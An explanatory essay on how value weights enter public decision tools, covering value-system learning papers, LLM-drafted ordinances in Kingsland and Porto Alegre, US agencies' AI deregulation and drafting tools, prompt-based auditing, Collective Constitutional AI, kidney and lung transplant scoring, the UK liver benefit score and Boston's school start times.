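Some researchers have recently questioned whether a society should have a single merged value system. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort, and had a program learn the weights. A single value system matched 80.7% of the choices, and three systems matched 84.5%. With three systems, about 262 travellers were in a group that put most weight on comfort, 88 in one that favoured time and 38 in one that favoured cost. Business travellers were overrepresented in the time group and shoppers in the cost group, although the program had no information about trip purpose. This is some evidence that the groups are real, but the gain in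 accuracy is modest.

The single system put practically all its weight on comfort, but this may reflect how comfort was defined rather than what Swiss travellers care about. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where only one of these was better, they left comfort undefined and let the program fill it in. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the program may have filled it in to fit the travellers' choices. "Comfort" could then include whatever else made people prefer a route. An auditor should therefore check how a tool defines each value before interpreting its weight.

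Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let agents form several agreements. Each agent starts with its own value system and a limit on how far it will move. Over many rounds, agents within each other's limits move closer together, and links break when the gap grows too wide. The main test used value systems that earlier researchers had estimated for 876 participants in an energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Depending on the limits, the method produced 1, 3, 8 or 45 groups. With 8 groups, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden.

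Participants' agreed systems were generally closer to their own values than the systems produced by ℓp-regression. The utilitarian version left some people very far from the result, and the egalitarian version narrowed the gaps but left most people worse represented than the new method did. The new method's advantage comes partly from the test's design, because smaller groups are easier to satisfy and the test uses squared distance, which the new method minimises and the p = 1 version does not. No resident negotiated the "agreements" or said how far he or she would concede. The researchers set the same limits for everyone in a run, using the quartiles and maximum of the distances between participants. They prefer the 8-group result as the best balance between closeness and readability. The municipality would still have to decide what to do when eight groups want different energy policies,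 though the paper suggests that different areas could have different ones.

The second test treated each of 36 European countries as one agent, so a small country counted as much as a large one. With the middle limit, the countries split into two groups, one mostly Eastern European and more religious, the other mostly Western European and more permissive. Tighter limits gave 11 groups, and looser ones gave one.

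Language models can also negotiate in words. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains pairs of model agents with opposed values, using 25 pairs of personas. One persona, for instance, always wants the cheapest option. Another model judges whether the two have agreed on a concrete plan. Its instructions let it find agreement once the main direction is settled, even if minor details remain open. For a public rule, those details could include who pays or who is exempt, so an audit would need to check which details the judge treats as minor.

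## What changes when a language model drafts the rule?

An official who asks a language model for an ordinance usually gets only text, with no score, list of alternatives or weights. The tax planners and norm-synthesis programs have a formula that an auditor can read. The values in a drafted rule come from the prompt, any template the official pasted in, the model's training and people's later edits. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and can do so without anyone noticing.

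Users sometimes make the main value choice in the prompt. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, reported that the council of Porto Alegre had passed an ordinance generated by ChatGPT. Councilman Ramiro Rosário submitted the text without changing it or telling his colleagues where it came from. In his prompt, which the South China Morning Post reprinted, he asked for a law to stop the water department charging property owners for replacing stolen meters. So Rosário had decided who would benefit before the model wrote anything. He didn't mention in the prompt who would pay instead, presumably the department's other customers.

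### Kingsland, Georgia

The best-documented case comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. The reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, and a few sent screenshots. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions, from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh described them in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

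Spell had heard a data center might be coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. In December 2025 he found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta, and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the document, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. The council passed the ordinance 3-0 in March 2026.

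The prompt stated no aim, but the ordinance contains many value choices. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), it required closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, and kept data centers 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases. These distances work like weights on the interests of neighbours and developers. Along a 2,000-foot boundary with a residential zone, a 500-foot setback takes up about 23 acres and a 300-foot one about 14, so the larger setback gives neighbours 200 more feet of distance but leaves the developer roughly 9 fewer acres for a data center.

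The ordinance also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). That moved a decision about the city's water from the council to the official who had asked for the draft. An auditor would want to know whether the waiver came from DeKalb's text, from ChatGPT or from Spell. The ordinance also allowed large data centers in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland's code doesn't have.

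The council apparently didn't know how the text was written. One member praised it before the vote and added, "I don't know who put it together". AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before votes, and that the city had no written policy on AI. It also describes an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT wrote from a single prompt and the council passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

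In the case of an ordinance on backflow (used water getting back into the public supply), ChatGPT affected which measures the city considered as well as how they were worded. It offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff, and Spell accepted each offer with a "yes". Two weeks later the city adopted the package with hardly any changes. The water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, adds that the superintendent didn't recognise another of the fees.

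Spell replied that every ordinance gets human review, and that if ChatGPT produces something that meets the city's needs without editing, the city will use it as written. He also told Hsieh that handing off this work gave him time to manage construction projects in person. A careful reviewer would probably have noticed a zoning district that doesn't exist. Review could still have happened, since a person can read a text carefully and find nothing to change, and chat logs don't record time spent reading elsewhere.

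The city dropped the data center ordinance mainly for procedural reasons. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and the city had not held one, though Spell maintains that it may not have been necessary. He learned of the problem in April from Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local group. Later that day, while drafting an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to reword a passage so that it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law. The city then published an apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and the council later rescinded it. The city's stated reasons were the procedure and the ordinance's fit with its zoning code, so nobody had to defend the setback or the waiver.

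Kingsland is unusual mainly because its records are public. *Should officials use AI to write laws?* (DiRienzo, 2026) describes a dispute in Fulton County, also in Georgia, where a commissioner accused colleagues of relying on AI to draft major county policy.

### Federal agencies

US federal agencies have used or planned to use language models to review, repeal and write regulations. Some of the agencies' documents contain a written aim.

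In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a slide presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The presentation described a tool that would review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* quotes the plan to produce "a delete list of 50% of all Federal Regulations". Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reports that the stated benefit was trillions of dollars in lower compliance costs.

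The plan thus set the share of rules to delete before agencies had finished reviewing them. Congress often lets an agency decide how strict to be, so a safety rule that goes beyond the legal minimum could also fail the plan's test, however many lives it saves. Lower compliance costs benefit the businesses that bear them, but to find out whether the country gains, one would have to subtract what everyone else loses when the rules are deleted.

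Slides about a tool called SweetREX, presented at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), come closer to stating an objective. In the documents from HUD (2026), the "deregulation goal" is to remove provisions that may represent overreach or impose unnecessary burdens. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the tool was meant to find rules that impose costs on private enterprise, limit business innovation or use race-based classifications, criteria that don't include a rule's benefit to tenants.

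FedScoop reports that the tool would recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete" for each rule, attorneys would review the suggestions, and staff would make the final decision. It is unclear how much of this plan HUD carried out. The advocacy group Public Citizen notes that the department hasn't said whether it deployed SweetREX. However, three HUD employees told the Washington Post in 2025 that the department had recently used DOGE's deregulation tool, and the presentation mentioned decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's rules.

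In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The main reason given was speed. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." He also called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted this, and one called it "a marketing thing".

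At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, as one attendee recalled, lacked the text of the regulation. Keywords don't include an objective, yet a transport safety rule has to reflect some view of how much cost is worth bearing to prevent a death. Staff who start from a finished draft must work out which view it implies.

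Agencies use the preambles of such documents to explain why they chose one option over another, but another attendee remembered the presenter describing most of what goes into them as "word salad". If a model writes the explanation after officials have made their choice, the text may read well but leave out their real reasons. Broughel (2026) similarly argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that hoping AI will make bureaucracy easier to scrutinise means assuming that the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used.

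Critics inside and outside the department worry about mistakes. DOT's former acting AI chief, Mike Horton, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people are left to check the drafts.

A different objection concerns values. Skerry, in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a Public Citizen memo, argues that writing rules involves moral judgements that a model can't make, such as what clean air is worth or whether to treat immigrants supportively or punitively. Better models would weaken the objection about mistakes, but they would not remove this one, because a model that never got a fact wrong would still have to give clean air some weight. I would put the point a little differently from Skerry, though: -

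 a model's draft always contains such a judgement, and the trouble is that no official has to own it.

There is a reasonable case for using the models anyway. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) compares them to diligent junior employees, who can review literature, set out competing views and polish prose as long as a senior person really checks the work. Officials have always delegated drafting to fallible people. But an auditor can ask a junior lawyer why a clause is there, whereas a model asked the same question generates a new explanation that may have little to do with how the clause arose.

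The law professor Bridget Dooling notes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, so people who might sue can't tell which rules to challenge (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026).

In San Francisco, by contrast, an AI tool did the searching and people judged what to drop. The tool went through nearly 16 million words of municipal codes and resolutions and found all the reports that the codes require. The city attorney's office then asked departments which reports were obsolete or unnecessary, and proposed deleting or consolidating 174 of them (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*, 2025). Departments have an interest in getting rid of reports they have to write, so it still matters whom the office asked.

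### Bills in the House

The evidence from Congress so far is mostly about workload. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation for which a reporter interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. One person who had advised the office said it spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would need to write them from scratch. Four congressional staffers said using AI for drafting was becoming routine.

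The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three times the number that members introduced. Since the 2019–20 Congress, its number of attorneys has grown by 59%, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. None of these figures measures the effect of AI, and the claim about fixing bills rests on one anonymous source.

When a lawyer fixes a draft instead of writing one, its value choices can also go unexamined. A lawyer who starts from an idea has to ask the member's office who should be covered, who should be exempt and who should pay. A complete draft already answers these questions, and a lawyer who is short of time may correct the cross-references without asking whether anyone chose the answers. The public rarely sees this process. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions an exception. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's use of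 Claude on a defence bill came to light because some of the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record.

### Auditing a draft through its prompts

Although an auditor can't infer a welfare weight from an ordinance, records make it possible to find out where each clause came from and how easily it could have been different. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to log each use of generative AI on a form and to use a separate account for city work so that public and personal records don't mix. For an audit, the log should also include the full prompts, any pasted documents, every draft, the model's name and the date.

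With these, the auditor can trace where clauses came from. For Kingsland, the auditor would compare DeKalb's proposal, ChatGPT's successive drafts and the adopted ordinance, and mark where each clause first appears. A 500-foot setback copied from DeKalb would reflect the priorities of a much more urban county. If the setback first appeared in ChatGPT's draft, the auditor would look for a reason in the prompts but might not find one.

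The auditor could next rerun the prompt and change only the stated aim, asking for the same ordinance with no aim, then with the aim of protecting residents, then with the aim of attracting investment. A model's drafts vary by chance, so a single draft of each proves little. Suppose the waiver appears in 15 of 50 drafts when the prompt states no aim and in 30 of 50 when it mentions investment. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points, so the stated aim very probably affects whether the waiver appears.

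The same test works on a tool that recommends repeals. An auditor could replace "costs on private enterprise" in the instructions with "costs on tenants" and run all 1,083 sections of HUD's rules again. The sections that change from "delete" to "keep" are the ones where the choice of whose costs count decided the outcome. A list of those sections would probably be more useful to a housing committee than a general statement about the tool's bias.

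Ascher similarly recommends that agencies' own reviewers see the prompts behind a draft, watch for prompts that build in the desired conclusion, and repeat a question with slightly different wording. He adds that agreement across several outputs gives more confidence in a result. That holds better for facts than for values, since a model can write 500 feet every time without 500 feet being the right distance.

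Comparing models has the same limit. In 2025 Röttger and colleagues published *IssueBench*, a set of 2.49 million prompts that ask for help with writing about 212 political issues. They found that biases on these issues were common and remarkably similar across models. If five models all put the same clause in an ordinance, they may have learned from similar text.

Changing the person affected can also change a model's output. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice about a named individual, for instance in negotiations over buying a car, and changed only the name. The advice was systematically less favorable for names associated with racial minorities and women, and least favorable for names associated with Black women. Including a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the bias, while other kinds of detail had inconsistent effects. This suggests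 that an official who specifies a setback or a fee leaves less room for the model's defaults than one who describes the town at length. Neither experiment tested ordinances, however, and a long legal text requires a model to make many more choices.

Reruns show only what the tested model tends to write, not what the official wanted. If the company has withdrawn the version that Spell used, the auditor can test only its successors.

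### Models that condense what the public wants

An agency could try to fill the gap in the prompt with the public's views. Agencies already use models to process comments on proposed rules, but this also involves value choices. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a rule. Someone who supports a rule only if it exempts small clinics doesn't fit any of these labels well. In the SweetREX slides, the software groups the arguments in the comments, the legal team selects which ones to use, and the software emails a draft of the final rule within minutes.

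Comments are also a poor sample of the public. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general that found nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fabricated. Language models have since made plausible comments almost free to produce.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a sample of about 1,000 American adults helped write a "constitution", a list of principles that a language model uses during training to judge its own answers. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

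The organisers still made many of the decisions. They chose to ask only Americans, although people elsewhere also use the models. They wrote the statements that started the discussion and removed contributions they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Afterwards they merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. Merging can change the balance of a constitution, because an idea kept as three principles comes up more often in training than one kept as a single principle.

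The organisers also decided what counted as agreement. Polis had sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the organisers ranked statements by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other, with a small correction for low numbers of votes. Suppose one group has 80% of the voters. A statement supported by 90% of that group and 30% of the other has 78% support overall but scores 0.27. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, and a simple majority count would have produced a different list.

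The measure also excludes proposals on which the groups disagree. Participants proposed that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither made the final list. A model trained on the public constitution will still get questions on which individual rights and the common good conflict, and the rest of its training will determine how it answers them.

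The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on tests of language and maths. These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but they can't establish that the principles represent what Americans want, since that depends on the choices about sampling, merging and agreement.

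In 2025, OpenAI instead asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank sample answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and considered changing the document where the two differed. Participants didn't have to write principles, which is hard to do well, but they could only react to the questions and answers they were shown. OpenAI selected those questions, and its staff decided which changes to adopt, postpone or reject.

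## How were the weights for ranking transplant patients chosen?

Americans have argued publicly for years about the weights in a scoring formula for donated organs. More than 500,000 Americans are on dialysis, but surgeons performed only 27,574 kidney transplants in 2025, so the order of the waiting list matters. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network.

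The older rules sort patients into classes, and everyone in a higher class comes before everyone in a lower one. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* recounts that the OPTN's Board approved a different approach, called continuous distribution, in December 2018. This approach gives each patient a single score for each available organ, and small differences between patients lead to small differences in score. Lung allocation moved to the new system in March 2023. The kidney project has taken longer, and its committee has published much of its intermediate work, including weights it tried but didn't adopt.

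### How the score works

The composite allocation score is a weighted sum. Each attribute of a patient, such as waiting time, gets a rating that usually runs from 0 to 1, and the formula multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights add up to 100 points, and each weight is the most that its attribute can normally contribute. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) sets out the draft rating scales for kidneys. The rating for waiting time is the number of years waited divided by 10, so it goes above 1 for the roughly one patient in ten who has waited more than 10 years. The rating for proximity is 1 within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, 0.85 at 250 miles and 0.25 at 500.

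Suppose two invented patients, Ana and Ben, are equal on everything else. Ana has waited 14 years and is 500 miles away. Ben has waited one year and is 50 miles away. One draft set of weights gives waiting time 3.9 points and proximity 7.9:

Ana: 1.4 × 3.9 + 0.25 × 7.9 = 7.4

Ben: 0.1 × 3.9 + 1 × 7.9 = 8.3

Ben gets the kidney. If the weight on proximity falls to 5.9, Ana has 6.9 points and Ben has 6.3, so Ana gets it. The switching value is about 6.8. (The two points taken from proximity have to go somewhere, but they don't affect the order if they go to an attribute on which Ana and Ben are equal.)

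The rating scales matter as much as the weights. The draft scale gives Ana a proximity rating of 0.25. If the rating instead fell in a straight line from 1 at 50 miles to 0 at 5,181 miles, where the draft scale also ends, she would get 0.91 and rank well above Ben under either weight.

### What the community was asked

The kidney committee chose ten attributes under five goals. The medical urgency goal has one attribute of the same name. Survival after the transplant covers tissue matching and longevity matching, which steers the best kidneys towards the patients expected to live longest. Candidate biology covers blood type and antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys. Patient access covers children, people who once donated an organ, people whose kidneys failed after a transplant of another organ (the "safety net" group) and waiting time. Placement efficiency has one attribute, proximity.

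To find out how people weighed these, the OPTN ran a public exercise from January to March 2022 using the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons of two things at a time. For each pair, a participant says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Someone might call medical urgency 3 times as important as waiting time, waiting time twice as important as proximity, and urgency 6 times as important as proximity. These answers are consistent because 3 times 2 is 6, so the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. If the last answer had been 9, the answers would be inconsistent, and the method would produce compromise weights of roughly 70%, 21% and 9%.

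The exercise had eight items, which made 28 pairs, because the committee thought clinical data could settle the balance within biology and within survival. Each item was an extreme case, such as a patient with no remaining way to get dialysis or one who had waited 10 to 15 years. Extreme cases suit the formula because only a patient at the top of the scale gets the full weight. They also made the results sensitive to wording. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description of a "very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away.

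Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part. Transplant hospital staff made up 65% of them, and the general public made up 1%. Patients made up 10%, or about 43 people, most of them recipients or recipients' relatives. The unweighted results therefore mostly reflect the opinions of hospital staff. Larkin also gives a version that counts each of the six groups equally, but this gives about four members of the public as much influence as 280 hospital staff. Neither version fairly represents the people the rule affects, and Larkin warns the committee that the exercise is not an opinion survey.

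The weights varied between groups, and people within the same group often disagreed, so many comparisons resulted in moderate preferences or near ties. Medical urgency ranked first on average across the groups, and placement efficiency ranked last. Participants also favored children and patients who were very hard to match over patients with an excellent longevity match.

The participants' comments included views that the averages leave out. One thought a past donor should get the kidney "every time", even ahead of someone about to die, because the donor had given up a spare kidney for someone else. Another would have left out medical urgency because hospitals could manipulate it. A third suggested offering the kidney to the past donor first and letting that person decide whether to pass it on, which no set of weights can express.

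### Working back from the results

Comparing two patients doesn't show what effect a weight will have. For example, a participant who wants more priority for children can't know from the exercise how many children would get a kidney sooner, or who would wait longer. The committee used the exercise to draw up a first set of weights and sent it to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which simulates allocation policies on past data. It then brought in a team from MIT so that the committee could specify the results it wanted and a program could search for weights that produced them.

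Slow simulation had been the obstacle. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model as the OPTN's simulator. They simulated 50,000 policies, which would have taken about 34 years on a single computer with the old program and takes nine days with the new one. Committee members could explore the results and run their own searches on an interactive website.

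The committee chose six things to minimise: deaths on the waiting list, transplants that fail within a year, and the gaps in transplant rates by blood type, geography, race and sex. It also required that children, the hardest-to-match patients and patients with blood type B receive at least as many transplants as under the current policy, and that average waiting time at transplant not fall, which keeps kidneys going to people who have waited long. Two other constraints varied, and the committee arrived at four sets of weights, called A2 to D2.

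| | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on median travel distance (current policy = 100) | 100 | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| Minimum transplants for the fifth of patients with the best expected survival (current policy = 100) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Weight on longevity matching | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Weight on tissue matching | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Weight on waiting time | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
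| Weight on proximity | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Who ranks first | Ben | Ana | Ana | Ana |

The other six weights are the same in all four: 40 for antibodies, 10 for children, 9.6 each for medical urgency and past donors, 9.3 for blood type and 3.2 for the safety net.

Targets are easier to discuss than weights. A committee member may have no opinion on whether longevity matching should get 6.4 points or 4.3, but can say whether a 3% drop in transplants for the patients expected to live longest is acceptable. That drop is the only difference between the limits for B2 and C2. Setting targets still involves value choices. Most of the constraints use the current policy as their baseline, which protects each group's present share whether or not that share is fair. The published list of goals includes six quantities to minimise but no rate of exchange between them, so a reader can't tell how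 many extra deaths on the waiting list would be too many to accept for a smaller racial gap.

The optimised weights are also quite different from the priorities in the public exercise. Medical urgency came first in the exercise, but it gets slightly less weight than being a child and about a quarter of the weight on antibodies. Proximity came last, but it gets more weight than waiting time in every version. The weights exaggerate some of this difference, because only patients whose antibodies rule out at least 99.99% of donors get all 40 points for antibodies, and the rating scale gives most other patients few or none. The MIT team had redesigned that scale after an earlier one reduced access for the patients who are hardest to match. An auditor who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that antibodies largely determine most patients' scores.

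The committee made some choices without the optimiser. It had considered extending longevity matching to all patients, but simulations showed fewer transplants for people aged 35 to 50 and more failed transplants among older recipients, and public comments were mixed. It kept the existing rule, which matches only the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of patients expected to live longest.

### Who had the final word on kidneys

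The committee recommends a policy, the public comments on it, and the OPTN's Board decides. Federal rules limit what the Board can choose. For example, a patient's place of residence may count only to the extent that other aims, such as efficient placement, require it.

In September 2023, before there was a proposal to vote on, the Board told the committee to pursue new goals. It wanted fewer donated kidneys to go unused, fewer to be allocated out of sequence (to someone other than the next patient on the list), and possibly a faster route for kidneys that are hard to place. Until then, Temple writes, the main aim had been to move to a points system with minimal disruption. The community exercise and two rounds of simulation were already finished, and none of the exercise's 431 participants had weighed the risk of a kidney going unused against any other consideration.

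At first, nobody could reliably simulate the new goal either. In its 2024 request report, SRTR said it was unknown whether a simulation could credibly predict how many organs would go unused. By November it had tested nine combinations of models and found one that worked fairly well, though it slightly underestimated the number of unused kidneys. None of the nine could reliably simulate how long a kidney spends on ice, which is one reason hospitals turn kidneys down.

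The public comments in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) are mostly supportive, and many of the objections concern logistics. The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, which represents the groups that recover and place organs, wrote that sharing kidneys more widely had improved equity but led to the loss of transplantable kidneys. Commenters from one region worried about cost and complexity, and suggested putting speed ahead of strict equity for lower-quality kidneys. They also asked whether small differences in score are meaningful. That question applies to Ana and Ben, who are less than one point apart under either weight on proximity. Some tie-break is unavoidable, but a score with decimals can make a near-tie look like a meaningful difference.

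Emma Roberts, a patient waiting for a transplant, asked the OPTN to stop delaying. She argued that it should adjust the new system to deal with out-of-sequence allocation, rather than repair the old system first and replace it later. Keeping the current rule during a long consultation is also a choice of weights, but nobody has had to defend that choice.

The committee had planned a third round of simulations and a full proposal by the end of 2025. As of May 2026, kidneys were still going to patients under the older classes, and none of the four sets of weights had been used to rank a real patient.

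### What happened to the lung score

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos and colleagues, describes how an earlier version of the MIT method helped the OPTN design the lung score now in use. Simulations predicted that the score would cut deaths on the waiting list by about 20%. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports that in early analyses transplant rates have risen and deaths on the waiting list have fallen. These results are encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of other changes.

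Two problems came up in October 2025. Patients with blood type O seemed to have trouble getting lungs, and the lung committee met on 14 October to plan a remedy (OPTN, 2025). The other problem was a rise in out-of-sequence allocation, which a preliminary HRSA analysis linked to the new score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes the link as a correlation. The Board told the committee to propose changes that would reduce out-of-sequence allocation while protecting equity and patients on the waiting list.

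The committee ran simulations and unanimously opposed changing the points, but the Board changed them on 20 November. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* explains that the Board took points from height, antibodies and blood type and gave them to travel efficiency, now called placement efficiency. Height matters because short patients need small lungs. The Board therefore reduced the weight on blood type five weeks after the committee had met to help patients with blood type O.

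The Board's reason was that a nearby patient is easier to reach in time. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) says the new weights will cut travel distances and simplify the work of transplant programmes. If organ procurement organisations skip the list because working through distant offers takes too long, putting more nearby patients near the top might make them skip it less often. The patient groups think the Board acted before anyone had established whether that is why they skip it. In a letter that 17 other organisations supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself and that the committee's own modelling showed more deaths on the waiting list, especially among hard-to-match patients.

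The change was difficult to contest because the new weights had already been in use for weeks when commenters objected. The Board acted under an emergency procedure, which requires public comment within six months but allows the change to start first. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and comments closed on 3 July. In OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026), the lung transplant programme at Penn supported continued evaluation of the score but said the evidence for this change was insufficient. Another commenter asked the Board to reverse its vote.

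The dispute also shows a weakness in choosing weights by simulated results. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that organ allocation is closer to a game than to a fixed optimisation problem, because hospitals, procurement organisations, doctors and patients all respond to the rules. Weights that do well in a simulation where organisations follow the list may do worse in practice if organisations depart from it.

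### A five-year horizon in Britain

The United Kingdom ranks most adults waiting for a liver differently. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has used a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between how long a patient is predicted to live with the liver on offer and without it. The liver goes to the patient with the highest score. The formula has no list of weights for a committee to debate, because a day of life counts the same for every patient. But it gives no weight to days beyond the next five years.

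This limit works against younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. Over five years, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one gains 4.3, so the older one gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the gains are 27.6 and 11.3 years. The younger patient ranks first only if the horizon is longer than 13.7 years.

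*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) modelled the score with data from patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were about equally ill on the usual measures of liver disease, but the older group's median score was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706. Predicted survival with a transplant was similar, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, out of a possible 1,826. Almost the whole gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

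Attia and colleagues note that after the score was introduced, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates became more equal across ages. A five-year prediction is also easier to check against records than a 15-year one. But Attia and colleagues point out that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions of benefit inaccurate, and a longer horizon would not correct a wrong estimate of how long a young patient can survive without a transplant.

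## What do disputed public algorithms show about who set the objective?

The kidney committee published its draft weights long before using them, but with many public algorithms, people learn what the designers valued only when they get a result, such as a new school timetable or an exam grade. Disputes in Boston, England, Pennsylvania and Amsterdam left enough of a record to trace who made which choices. In general, politicians or senior officials set a broad goal, and agency staff and researchers turned it into numbers. Some of the effects that people objected to most came from things nobody had put in the objective.

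### Boston's school start times

In 2016 Boston spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its school budget, on busing nearly 30,000 students, according to an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. The school district held a competition for a better system, and a team from MIT won. A bus costs less per child if it can serve several schools in turn, so the district also had the team work out new school start times.

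The team's program scored each timetable by a weighted sum of how badly it did on each objective, and searched for the lowest score. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, write that the school district determined both the objectives and the weights. The district had four main aims, which it wanted to achieve equitably: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and savings to spend in classrooms. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked the one labeled "Optimal" in the paper. The Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the general criteria in late 2017.

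The district had also surveyed parents and staff, who scored each start time from 1 to 7. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. The preference of a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start therefore counted the same as that of one who would find it annoying. The district decided that parents should count twice as much as staff. It eventually gave up on maximising the survey score because parents within each school disagreed so much that any time would have had supporters and critics.

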